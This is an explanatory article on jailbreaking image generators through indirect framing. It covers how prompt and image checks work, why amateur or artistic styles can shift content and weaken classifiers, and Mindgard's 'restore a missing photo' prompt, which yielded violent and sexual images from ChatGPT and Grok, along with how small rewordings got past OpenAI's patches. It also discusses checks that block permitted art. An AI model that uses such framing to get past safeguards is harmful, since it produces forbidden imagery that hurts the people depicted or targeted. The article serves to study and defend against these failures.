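# Jailbreaking image generators through indirect framing, such as asking for an amateur or unpolished drawing

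## How an image generator decides what to draw and what to block

A text-to-image system turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok include one. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), published on September 8, ChatGPT's developer OpenAI reported more than 3 billion pictures a week. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) gives the company's figure two months later as 4 billion. Images 2.6 came out on November 4, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026).

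Every large developer has a content policy, a set of rules on what its system may depict, and builds safeguards that refuse or withhold pictures that break those rules. A prompt that gets a system to produce what the policy forbids is called a jailbreak. Prompts usually include some framing as well as a subject. The framing may be a purpose, style, author or setting, as when a user asks for a textbook plate, a child's drawing or the repair of an old photograph. Since 2024, researchers, journalists and ordinary users have documented cases in which changing the framing but not the subject altered what a system drew or what its safeguards let through.

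### From the request to the picture

When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a lighthouse, several programs handle the request before any picture comes back. ChatGPT is a hosted system, meaning it runs on the developer's servers.

A language model receives the user's prompt first and may rework it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, explains that in the "thinking" mode introduced in April 2026, the system reasons about the request, can search the web, and turns a basic prompt into a researched and planned image. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* adds that the time spent on reasoning depends on the mode the user selects. Mediasat reports that outside developers can set how much planning Images 2.6 does before drawing. The instructions that guide the image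 can therefore be much longer than the user's prompt, and if the prompt is vague, they include details that nobody specified. They may also leave out parts of a harmful request, because OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn adversarial requests into safe ones.

The next step is the prompt check, a safeguard that reads the request before an image exists. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes two rounds of it. First, a language model compares the request with the policy and refuses violations before anything reaches the image model. Then a monitor, a second model trained to reason about both the policy and the prompt's intent, examines all the text together with any pictures the user has uploaded, because an ordinary holiday photograph and an ordinary-sounding instruction can add up to a malicious edit.

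If the request passes, the image model generates a picture. In the image check, the monitor then examines the finished picture and either releases or withholds it.

Slower safeguards back up these steps. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, hash-matching (which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material), user reports and human reviewers. Much of this work concerns accounts and patterns of use, so OpenAI can use it to punish or deter misuse that the fast checks let through. Someone who runs a freely downloadable image model on a home computer has only the model, without any of these safeguards unless they install them.

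The sequence gives a simple way to think about failure. Let *a* be the chance that a prompt passes the prompt check, *b* the chance that the image model then draws something forbidden, and *m* the chance that the image check misses it. The chance that the user sees a forbidden picture on one try is

p = a × b × m.

With invented values of 50%, 20% and 20%, p is 2%. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so m is the miss rate for pictures whose prompts have already passed the first check, and those pictures may well be harder than average to catch. Framing can raise any of the three factors. A claim of educational purpose might raise a, and an unfamiliar visual style might raise m. How framing raises b is less obvious and depends on how image models work.

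### Why a word about style changes the whole picture

An image model learns from an enormous number of pictures paired with text about them. It learns, roughly, how probable every possible picture x is given a prompt c, written p(x | c). It draws by sampling from that distribution, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time.

There are two main ways of taking the sample. OpenAI (2025), in an addendum to the system card of its GPT-4o model, contrasts its older DALL·E, a diffusion model, with GPT-4o's image generation, which is autoregressive. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise over many steps, with the prompt steering each step. An autoregressive model builds the picture out of small pieces in sequence, and predicts each piece from the prompt and the pieces already in place:

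p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

The difference matters little here because in both designs the whole prompt influences every step. Neither design determines the subject first and adds a style afterwards, the way a phone app applies a filter to a finished photo.

In the lighthouse example, a prompt with no other instruction will most likely produce a postcard view, with a white tower, a blue sea and good weather. If the prompt asks for an architect's blueprint of the lighthouse, the sea disappears, the tower becomes pale lines on a blue ground, and measurements appear down the side. If it asks for a holiday snapshot, there is a fair chance that a family will be standing in front of the lighthouse, even though the prompt mentions no people, because holiday snapshots tend to have families in them. The word "snapshot", which looks like an instruction about style,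 also affects what the picture contains.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Write s for the subject and f for the framing. Then

p(x | s, f) ∝ p(x | s) × p(f | x, s),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In words: adding a framing reweights all the pictures of the subject according to how well the framing would serve as a description of each. Now let V stand for the set of pictures that the content policy forbids. The same rule gives

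P(V | s, f) = P(V | s) × P(f | V, s) / P(f | s).

The fraction at the end compares how often the phrase accompanies forbidden pictures of the subject with how often it accompanies pictures of the subject overall. Suppose one in 1,000 pictures of a subject is forbidden, and a certain phrase accompanies the forbidden ones five times as often as it accompanies pictures of the subject overall. Adding the phrase to the prompt raises the forbidden share to one in 200, even though the phrase may contain nothing that a prompt check could flag.

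Real models only approximate this. Developers deliberately alter the distribution, starting with the training data. OpenAI uses classifiers to keep explicit and otherwise harmful material out of that data, according to the Images 2.5 card. Filtering lowers P(V | s, f) for every s and f but cannot bring it to zero, because a model can combine things it learned from separate, harmless pictures. Later training and prompt rewriting change the probabilities again, in ways outsiders cannot see. The formula can therefore indicate whether a change is likely to raise or lower risk, but it cannot be used to calculate a real system's risk.

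Developers regulate some style words directly. When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generation, it blocked artists' names in prompts but allowed studio styles, and users made many pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* notes that ChatGPT still sometimes refused Ghibli requests, apparently against OpenAI's intention.

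### What the policies forbid, and where they leave room

OpenAI divides its rules between two documents. The one that binds users, *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, 2026, prohibits using OpenAI's services for, among other things, threats and harassment, promotion of self-harm, terrorism and violence, sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content, and any sexualization of people under 18. It also prohibits using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" and specifically mentions photorealistic images, so a portrait's style can affect whether it breaks this rule. The document has no general exception for art or teaching, but OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners case by case.

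The other document is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the edition of October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) bars erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activities, and extreme gore, but makes an exception for science, history, news, art and any other setting "where sensitive content is appropriate". The rule covers images as well as text and audio. The model may also depict hateful material for critical or educational purposes, so long as the result does not endorse it. In one worked example, a user asks for a line of extremist propaganda for a lesson. OpenAI approves the answer that labels the line as propaganda and explains the harm, and rejects the answer that reproduces the line without critical framing.

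Other parts of the Model Spec are much stricter. An educational or historical purpose does not make "restricted" content acceptable, such as sensitive personal data or working instructions for serious harm. Sexual content about minors is forbidden even when the user asks for it as a story. The only exception for restricted content is transformation, which means translating, summarizing or reformatting material that the user has supplied. Even then, the model may not "create or infer missing parts" of anything disallowed. OpenAI's examples of transformation all involve text, but the limit clearly bears on requests to repair or complete a picture, where the task is to infer the missing parts.

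OpenAI revised the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises, outdated guidance and the description of a model's limits, not the rule on erotica and gore. OpenAI has considered loosening that rule for adults, and wrote in the 2025 edition that it was exploring a "grown-up mode" that would give them more freedom. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, OpenAI postponed the launch in early spring 2026 after a council of well-being experts warned of emotional dependence.

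Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids sexually explicit content and content that facilitates violent extremism, self-harm, non-consensual intimate imagery, hatred, violence or deceptive impersonation. Its example of sexually explicit content is content created for "pornography or sexual gratification", so the rule takes the picture's purpose into account. Google may make exceptions for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations", or where the benefits to the public substantially outweigh the harms. When Google announced the new wording in *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, it also listed journalistic and academic uses, and said it was not changing how it enforced its rules.

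OpenAI attaches its exceptions to particular kinds of content and writes them as instructions for the model to apply when it handles a request. Google's sentence applies to the whole list, including child sexual abuse if read literally, but commits Google to nothing, since the company "may" make an exception. A user cannot tell from it whether a given anatomical study will be allowed. It also contains no test that a program could apply, although a support page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes using automated systems and human reviewers to detect misuse.

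xAI takes a looser line in the terms of service for Grok. They warn users that suggestive or coarse input may bring sexual or violent output, in a passage that Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) quotes. On circumvention all three companies agree. OpenAI forbids "circumventing our safeguards", Google forbids manipulating a model into contravening its policies, and an older version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids getting around safeguards except for members of an official red team. Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system in order to find and fix its faults. OpenAI's list of prohibited uses also includes "unsolicited safety testing", which leaves an independent researcher in an awkward position.

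Exceptions make the rules much harder to enforce, but a system without them would refuse history teachers, medical illustrators and newspapers along with everyone else. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay from inside OpenAI, relays a remark by the author's colleague Jason Kwon that "the safest model is the one that refuses everything", along with the reply that models have another purpose.

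No filter can cleanly separate acceptable images from unacceptable ones. Whether a detailed picture of a wound is a surgical illustration or gore depends on its purpose, which the picture doesn't show. The system has only the user's word for that purpose, and anyone can claim to be a surgeon. OpenAI recognizes the same problem in the Model Spec's discussion of political persuasion. In one example, a user describes himself and asks the model to change his vote. OpenAI comments that if the model complied, anyone could get around the rule "by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate".

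A prompt check should consider a request's framing only where the policy allows exceptions, since ignoring it there would mean applying the rule wrongly. But the same monitor also handles categories without exceptions, and a model that has learned to give weight to an artistic purpose in one category may give it some weight in another. According to InternetUA, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation organization Humane Intelligence, argues that developers cannot yet rule out unwanted results completely because language models do not understand intent, context or moral norms as people do.

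### What counts as a jailbreak

A prompt counts as a jailbreak if the resulting picture breaks the content policy, regardless of what the user intended or how the prompt looks. People use the word for several situations that need different fixes.

In the most familiar kind of jailbreak, the user disguises a request for a forbidden picture, for instance with a false purpose or an indirect description. A correct reading of the prompt still reveals the violation, so a better prompt check can catch it. If the prompt check misses it, the image check can still block the picture.

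A prompt can also look harmless and still produce a forbidden picture. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for security flaws, reported in 2026 that both ChatGPT and Grok had produced sexual and violent images from prompts that didn't ask for them. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, called the ChatGPT prompt a completely innocent instruction, according to InternetUA. That describes the prompt's wording better than its origin, since Mindgard arrived at it by modifying a widely known template. Even so, a check for forbidden requests has little to detect in such a prompt, so blocking the picture depends almost entirely on the image check. xAI's warning about coarse input, which Axios quotes in its report on Grok, fits such a case poorly. An ordinary user could stumble on a prompt of this kind without doing anything wrong.

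An odd picture isn't the result of a jailbreak if the policy permits its content. An ugly portrait, a hand with seven fingers or a scrawl from a system known for polished images can give the impression that someone has bypassed a control, but OpenAI's tests would count such a picture as a safe generation if its content is allowed.

A refusal also does not prove that a rule forbids the requested image. In January 2026, a contributor to the Adobe forum thread *User guidelines AI needs a big tweak* wrote that Google's Nano Banana had refused to draw a young girl riding a giraffe on the ground that it does not depict minors "like that". Rewording such a request until it succeeds is not a jailbreak, because the resulting picture is not forbidden. However, OpenAI's ban on circumventing safeguards, read literally, has no exception for safeguards that block a permitted request by mistake.

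### Measuring how often the safeguards fail

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that yield a forbidden image under a stated definition of success. A person or a program judges whether each picture breaks the policy, and strict and lenient judging can produce very different rates from the same pictures. For Images 2.0, OpenAI took the consensus of ten judgements by an automated grader. The rate also depends on whether it is measured before or after the system's checks. In that test, which used prompts OpenAI had designed to provoke violations, the model in its standard mode drew a forbidden picture 22.0% of the time, but under 1% of attempts would have got such a picture past the checks. OpenAI could truthfully report either figure, so rates from different companies are comparable only if they were measured at the same stage.

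A check can also be measured by its precision, the share of flagged images that are violations, and its recall, the share of violations that it flags. For example, if 100 of 1,000 test pictures are forbidden and the check flags 120 pictures, 90 of them forbidden, its precision is 90/120, or 75%, and its recall is 90/100, or 90%. It lets 10 forbidden pictures through and blocks 30 harmless ones.

The same check would have much lower precision in everyday use, where forbidden pictures are rarer. Suppose that only one picture in 1,000 is forbidden, and that the check still catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 30 in every 900 harmless pictures. Out of a million pictures, it would catch 900 violations and withhold about 33,300 harmless ones. Recall would still be 90%, but precision would fall below 3%. At 4 billion pictures a week, the same error rate would block over 130 million harmless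 pictures, which is why a developer cannot simply tighten the check after each embarrassing story. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any check for a rare kind of content.

An attack success rate usually describes one try per prompt. Real users can press the button again. If each try succeeds with the same chance p, independently of the others, then all n tries fail with chance (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with chance

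1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a filter fails on 2% of tries and each try is independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 8% in 4 tries, 18% in 10, and slightly better than even in 35. To keep that chance below 5% over ten tries, a developer needs a failure rate of about 0.5% per try. Some products also return several images per request. The Decoder reports that Images 2.0 can return up to eight from a single prompt, but it makes them consistent with one another, so they are hardly independent tries.

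The formula's weak point is its assumption that tries are independent. An average of 2% may come from a few prompts that nearly always work and many that never do. If 2 prompts in 100 always succeed and the other 98 always fail, trying each one ten times leaves the share of successful prompts at 2%, far below the 18% that the formula predicts. Applying the formula to an average therefore overstates how many prompts will eventually get through, as long as the prompts and the system stay the same. But a determined user reads the refusal, changes the framing and tries again, and p can rise from one try to the next. A developer can limit n by watching for repeated attempts. Under OpenAI's rules, people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access.

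## The 2026 trend for badly drawn images, and what amateur framing changes

In late April 2026, a Korean creative director who goes by Garden Rush posted a prompt on Threads for getting ChatGPT to redraw an attached picture as carelessly as possible. He called it the most trivial prompt in the world. His examples were cats and well-known scenes from the Korean television show *Infinite Challenge*, reduced to wobbly black lines like those people used to draw with a mouse in Microsoft Paint. According to Asia Business Daily's *Draw It in the Most Trivial Way*, the prompt spread across Threads and X, where users tried it on memes and their own profile pictures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reposted one of the results and gave the company's official accounts scribbled profile pictures. On May 2, OpenAI added a "scribble" style to ChatGPT's image templates, which fill in the prompt for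 the user. Grok also got a template for the style.

Eric Hal Schwartz tried the style on his own photos for the TechRadar article *ChatGPT's latest viral trend turns your photos into terrible MS Paint doodles*. The model's drawing of a portrait of him in a chair kept the outline of the chair, the blue of his shirt and even the shoelaces, but the face only loosely resembled him. A photo of ruins in the Belize jungle became green loops and gray blocks. Schwartz found the drawings messy but not random. Digital Today, which covered his article, took the trend as a sign that users now enjoy deliberate clumsiness after years of image generators competing on realism.

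Gizmodo's *OpenAI's New Image Generator Is Trying to Take Your 6-Year-Old's Job* was more critical, complaining that the results looked like competent Paint drawings, without the awkward wrongness that the prompt had asked for. It also saw no sign that the trend would match the Ghibli wave of March 2025, when users made about 700 million images in a week, according to Asia Business Daily. The complaint about competence fits how these models work. A model asked for a bad drawing produces a picture that resembles the ones people describe as bad drawings, but its ability to draw doesn't get worse.

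None of these reports involves a forbidden picture. The craze matters here because it made amateur framing an ordinary part of the product. Amateur framing is any wording that attributes a picture to an unskilled artist or calls it rough, hurried or unfinished. OpenAI went further in September, when it listed sketch-based generation among the new features of ChatGPT Images 2.5. A developer that discovered a jailbreak involving crude drawings could not fix it by refusing crude drawings without disabling its own templates.

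### Why an unskilled artist changes the content

In the doodle trend, the user supplies a photo that determines most of the content, and the framing mainly removes detail. Without a photo, the framing also helps determine the content. A six-year-old's drawing of the lighthouse from the earlier example would probably include a sun in the corner, a family of stick figures and a name in wobbly capitals along the bottom, so a request for a child's drawing is likely to add these as well as shaky lines.

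A toy example with invented numbers shows the size of effect this can have. Suppose that writing appears in 5% of polished pictures of some subject and in 20% of crude ones, and that one in ten of the model's pictures is crude when the prompt doesn't mention finish. Writing then appears in

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

of pictures. If the user asks for a crude drawing, the share rises to 20%. Over ten tries, the chance of getting writing at least once is 40% for polished pictures and 89% for crude ones, although the user never asked for any writing.

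Writing is harmless in itself, but suppose that one in 50 of these inscriptions is a slur. Then 0.1% of polished pictures and 0.4% of crude ones contain a slur. This assumes that slurs are equally common in the writing on both kinds of picture, which may well be false, since the writing on a child's drawing is very different from the writing on a toilet wall.

Amateur framing can also make the output safer. A stick figure shows almost no anatomy, and a wound drawn in thick felt-tip is a red blob, so the framing may well make forbidden sexual or gory images less likely. It may make slurs, insults and hateful symbols more likely, because they take only a few strokes to draw. Both guesses are inferences from what such drawings usually look like.

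Experiments support the general mechanism. *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2022) isolated the effect of wording by fixing the random noise from which the model Stable Diffusion starts. Adding a smile to the description of a person produced a different person. Introducing the new wording only in the later steps of noise removal produced the same person, now smiling. One feature can therefore change while the rest stays the same, but someone who types a request into a chatbot normally supplies the whole prompt from the start.

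Mentioning a kind of person in a prompt can also change how objects are drawn. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) used five models to generate 8,000 images of eight everyday objects, such as cars, cups and clocks. It compared a neutral prompt with nine others, each mentioning an age group, a gender or an ethnicity. Prompts that mentioned elderly people or women moved the images furthest from the neutral version, with average divergence scores of 0.302 and 0.295, against 0.222 for middle-aged people. Any two batches of images differ somewhat, so the differences between groups are more informative than the scores themselves. These cues don't describe the artist, but "drawn by a beginner" is a similar sort of cue and probably affects the objects in the picture too.

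Content and style influence each other. In *Synthetic History* (2025), models tended to draw people from each past century in particular visual styles. When the researchers asked for photorealistic images and told the model to avoid black and white, the mix of styles for each century hardly changed, so a style instruction can fail to control the style.

It is harder to tell whether innocent wording can pull images toward content that a policy forbids, and there is less evidence. *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2021) describes pilot tests in which the names of Internet aesthetics produced images reminiscent of pornography and self-harm. The models of 2021 were much cruder than today's, and one of the subjects was the word "hate", which is not neutral.

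In a larger test, *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues wrote 1,496 descriptions of people with flattering, neutral or unflattering features. They generated 5,984 images with two open models and had 60 women and non-binary social media users rate 1,200 of them. None of the descriptions asked for sexual content, and the maker of one model had trained it on material it considered safe for work, yet 22% of the images were explicit. Dinkar and colleagues report that unflattering descriptions produced higher ratings for nudity and sexualization. The effect was modest, with a largest gap between any two groups of about 0.6 points on a six-point scale, and it varied significantly with the gender in the prompt. Because the study tested realistic photographs of unattractive people rather than unattractive drawings, it supports the mechanism but doesn't measure the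 size of the effect for doodles.

Such associations most likely come from training data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports an experiment with seven versions of the training data that contained different amounts of unsafe material. More unsafe material led to more unsafe output, most consistently for sexual content and nudity. Four additional safety classifiers showed the same pattern, but their estimates of the unsafe share in the best of the main conditions ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. Nobody outside the large developers knows what their collections of amateur drawings contain.

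Prompt rewriting is another way that amateur framing can change an image. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) gives an example in which a language model expanded a bare mention of a cab driver into a prompt for a documentary photograph of a man with a weathered face and a worn leather jacket in a vintage taxi. A rewriter given a request for an amateur drawing must also fill in what the amateur would have drawn. This may add to the image model's associations, or it may cancel them, since OpenAI can use this stage to steer toward safe content.

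Measurements in these studies show that a word about style or about a person changes things in the picture that the word doesn't mention. It is an inference that a word about clumsiness does the same, and that it ever makes forbidden content more likely.

### How clumsiness could affect the prompt check and the policy

A request for a silly scribble sounds innocent and, after the craze, is extremely common, so a prompt check has no reason to flag the phrase itself. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) treats artistic reframing as an established category of attack, in which the artistic context leads the filter to give less weight to the unsafe element.

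Calling a drawing clumsy does not hide its subject, and a language model that reads the whole request can still identify what the user wants. Amateur framing would raise the pass rate only if the check responded to the request's overall tone or allowed content because it was presented as a joke. The doodle template raises a different problem because its text is always the same and all the information about the subject is in the uploaded photo. A check that read only the text could not identify the subject. OpenAI's monitor reads text and images together, which is the right design for this case, but OpenAI has not published its error rate for requests of this kind.

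Artistic framing can also work against the attacker. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, kept artistic and cinematic language out of their harmful test prompts for open models because it might make the results less direct. In the formula p = a × b × m, framing that helps a request pass the prompt check (raising a) may make the image model less likely to draw the forbidden content (lowering b).

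OpenAI's policy may also be less strict about drawings. Besides the exceptions for art, its rule on likenesses leaves more room for a scribble of a politician than for a lifelike picture, since nobody would mistake the scribble for a photo. If ChatGPT refuses the lifelike version but draws the scribble, the user hasn't found a jailbreak. In the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI also names "heightened realism" as the new safety challenge, because it could lead to more convincing deepfakes.

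But this leniency doesn't apply to every category, and a safeguard fails if the model applying the rules extends it to the strict categories. No one has measured whether this happens with crude drawings. The Images 2.5 card breaks down its safety results by policy area, not by visual style.

### What image checks make of drawings

Researchers have tested something close to this question only for the image check. If most of the unsafe examples a check learns from are photographs, it may learn to recognize photographic skin, blood and weapons, and give lower scores to the same things in ink or paint.

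The fullest test is by now rather old. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, collected about 10,000 images, some from the web and some from a gallery of AI-generated pictures, and sorted them by hand into safe ones and eleven unsafe categories. They then ran eight classifiers on them and scored each by F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The check in the earlier example, with a precision of 75% and a recall of 90%, would have an F1 of 0.82. These are some of the scores that Qu and colleagues obtained:

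| Classifier | Category | F1 on web images | F1 on AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | Sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW Detector | Sexual | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | Sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Q16 | Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| GPT-4V | Violence | 0.774 | 0.712 |

MultiHeaded was the exception. Its developers had trained it on AI-generated images, and it did better on them. The others' weakness therefore seems to come largely from their training data, which is encouraging because developers can add more examples.

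However, the table compares web images with AI-generated ones, not photographs with drawings. Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the misclassified AI-generated images were either artistic in style or arranged in grids. To test whether these features caused the errors, they took 40 realistic unsafe images that the relevant classifiers had recognized correctly. They restyled each one as an oil painting at six strengths and rearranged it into grids of three sizes. After they removed variations whose content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. Three classifiers trained only on web images generally became less accurate as the oil-painting style grew stronger.

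This is the best evidence that style alone can weaken an image check, but it has clear limits. Seventeen originals is a small sample. The researchers started with images that the classifiers had got right, so accuracy could hardly do anything but fall, and its steady decline with strength is more convincing than the fact that it declined. An oil painting is also close to the opposite of a mouse-drawn doodle, so the result may not apply to amateur drawings. Changing only the style proved difficult in practice. Nine variations of each of 17 originals make exactly 153, so the researchers apparently dropped all versions of the other 23 originals, even though they had used an editing method designed to preserve shapes.

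In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three nudity classifiers on 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt and 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had removed. The researchers considered all of these works acceptable, but the classifiers flagged between 7.4% and 35.8% of the WikiArt nudes and between 21.5% and 47.9% of the contemporary works. An artistic style therefore doesn't guarantee that an image will pass a check, and for artists the more pressing problem is that checks block too much.

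The details nevertheless fit the idea that checks respond to a photographic look. Two thirds of the contemporary works were photographs or photorealistic drawings, and the classifiers flagged that group more often. The classifier OpenNSFW2 flagged 50.8% of female nudes from before 1800 but only 20.6% of those made since 2000. This may be because old masters painted bodies more naturalistically than many modern artists do, but Riccio and colleagues didn't test that explanation. If it is right, checks raise fewer false alarms on abstract pictures and miss more violations in them for the same reason.

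Crude drawings may be harder for automated detectors to judge. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) notes that the nudity detector NudeNet often misses body parts in low-quality images, though those images were degraded pictures, not neat doodles. When researchers measure jailbreaks with such a tool, a missed violation counts as a safe picture, so the system looks safer than it is. Unreliable judges distort much of the research on attacks in this way.

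Newer image checks are better, but progress is uneven. *SingGuard* (2026) tests models that screen images and text against a policy. The best score it reports on UnsafeBench is an F1 of 0.84, from GuardReasoner-VL. GPT-4V, the best performer in 2024, scored 0.71 overall, though the two tests may not have used the same part of the dataset. Another model in the *SingGuard* comparison, LlamaGuard3-Vision, scored 0.0025 at detecting weapons.

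Moderation tools available to platforms today still miss many harmful images. In an October 2026 study, Giakoumoglou and colleagues generated images with five open models, had people label 1,500 of them, and checked the labels against Google's ShieldGemma, Amazon's Rekognition and OpenAI's Moderation API, which is a service for outside developers, not the monitor inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's tool caught 68.6% of violent images but only 30.4% of sexual ones. It caught 4.3% of hateful images, and Rekognition caught 6.8%. ShieldGemma caught 56.0% of them, but fewer than one in four of its flags were correct. Neither OpenAI's tool nor ShieldGemma has a category for hate, so the researchers counted a high score in any category as a detection, which if anything favored the tools.

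Many of these pictures did not look like photographs. Raters judged 75.4% of the harmful images from one model, AbsoluteReality, to be unrealistic. Separate recall figures for realistic and unrealistic images would have answered the question about drawings, but the study reports recall only by category.

No published controlled study appears to isolate amateur framing. Such a study would request each subject on a fixed list with no style, as a polished illustration and as an unskilled drawing, and record what happens at the prompt check, in the image model and at the image check. People who had not seen the prompts would judge the pictures. A tester needs about 75 independent pictures for each framing to detect a rise from 5% to 20%, as in the toy example, with the usual 80% power at the 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, which is nearer the rates that matter in a well-protected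 product, takes about 2,300 for each framing. Anecdotes from users who tried a prompt a few times therefore can't show whether amateur framing makes a difference.

### Whether a crude drawing does less harm

Even if amateur framing gets more images past the checks, those images may matter less. A realistic fake can falsely convince people that a politician took a bribe or that a woman posed for a photo, but a doodle won't convince anyone and may not even be recognizable, as Schwartz found with his own portrait. On this view, a developer with limited resources should concentrate on photorealism and accept that some crude drawings will get through.

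The argument is sound for deception, but many categories in a content policy don't involve it. The antisemitic caricature known as the Happy Merchant is a simple cartoon that works as an insult because people recognize it, and nobody has to mistake it for a photograph. Qu and colleagues found it among 58 hateful images that both Q16 and GPT-4V had passed as safe. Giakoumoglou and colleagues likewise argue that unrealistic images can damage reputations, reinforce stereotypes and cause distress.

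Their own data shows that a model can fail badly on a content policy while making few images that would pass for photos. Raters found only 1.7% of the harmful images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 clearly realistic. Yet of the five models tested, it had the highest rates of harmful output for gore (98% of the prompts designed to provoke it), stereotypes (66%) and hate (70%). The raters scored how graphic a picture was and what it seemed intended to promote, so these figures measure the content of the images rather than injury to anyone.

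A crude or childish style may make some pictures more harmful. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies pictures that are dangerous because of what they help people do, such as forged records and diagrams of dangerous procedures. One of its examples is a cartoon poster with unsafe medication advice, where the friendly style could make the advice seem normal and invite imitation. Eleven image generators refused an average of only 2.45% of 669 requests for harmful pictures of this broader kind. Five dedicated safety detectors each caught between 1.6% and 44% of 500 resulting pictures that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful.

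Zhu and colleagues also tried a check based, in effect, on a picture's purpose. It tests separately whether the relevant content is present, whether it would do substantial harm and whether the visual presentation contributes to that harm, and it makes an exception where the context neutralizes the danger. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, it caught 90.8% of the harmful pictures and raised no false alarms on 200 harmless ones. That sample is too small to rule out a false alarm rate of 1.5%, which would mean an enormous number of false alarms at ChatGPT's scale. None of the tests depends on whether the picture looks like a photograph, so the check should in principle work on doodles as well as on fake documents, but nobody has tried it on amateur drawings.

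A sensible policy would therefore be more lenient toward crude drawings only where the harm depends on viewers believing the image is real. A scribble of a mayor is fine where a photorealistic image might mislead, but a slur is still hateful when scribbled. A sexual drawing of a real person falls in between, because it deceives nobody but may still humiliate its subject. Current tools are worst at detecting hate and stereotypes, the categories where a crude style is the weakest excuse, partly because people also disagree about them. In the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 for violence but only 0.61 for hate speech and 0.62 for stereotypes, and all eight raters came from the same country's culture. Adding more drawings to the training data would help a check recognize a swastika in crayon, but would help less with a caricature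 whose meaning depends on knowing whom it mocks.

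## The missing-photo prompt in ChatGPT and Grok

On May 8, 2026, within two weeks of the craze for bad drawings, Kris Kashtanova posted a joke prompt on X that asked ChatGPT to restore an attached photo, and told readers not to attach one. *ChatGPT e Gemini hanno un bug che genera immagini inquietanti* (2026), an Italian news report that reproduces the post, says users got back pictures that were bizarre, often unsettling and sometimes close to gruesome. Unlike the doodle trend, which used a real photo as the subject, this prompt asked ChatGPT to repair a photo that the user had not supplied.

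The security-testing company Mindgard also tried the prompt. In *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published on July 14, it reported that changing a word or two was enough to turn eerie pictures into violent and sexual ones.

### From the joke to the patches

Mindgard dates its tests to early May. Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* says Kashtanova apparently discovered the effect. If that is right, Mindgard started within days of the post, though the prompt may already have been going around.

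Mindgard alerted OpenAI in May and got an automated reply, according to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), which summarizes a BBC investigation. OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but Mindgard easily got around this. After the BBC contacted OpenAI in June, the company said it had introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Nairametrics reports that further small changes got past the new safeguards too.

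OpenAI therefore seems to have patched the problem twice, and Mindgard seems to have bypassed both patches, though the second bypass is less certain. Mindgard wrote in its July post that it was still waiting for a satisfactory fix, because a follow-up audit had produced the same behavior with only a minor variation of the prompt. It didn't date the audit, so this may be the bypass that the press covered in June.

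Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) dates Mindgard's first post about the case to June 22. That date is doubtful because Nairametrics covered the story on June 18, and by then people were already arguing online about the post's wording.

In February, Mindgard had already described a separate technique that got ChatGPT to make nude images and put public figures' faces on them. OpenAI said it had fixed the fault, but Mindgard adjusted the prompt and again got concerning results, according to Malwarebytes. In both cases, OpenAI appears to have blocked the wording that Mindgard reported but not close variants. Both reports come from the same company, which makes them weaker evidence of a pattern.

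### What happens when there is nothing to restore

A person asked to restore a photo that isn't there would ask where it is. An image model can only produce a picture from whatever it receives, so only the language model that handles the conversation could detect that the photo is missing.

Restoration is a problem of working backwards from damage to an original. Let y be the damaged photo, x a possible original and f the framing. An ideal restorer would weigh the possible originals according to

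p(x | y, f) ∝ p(y | x) × p(x | f).

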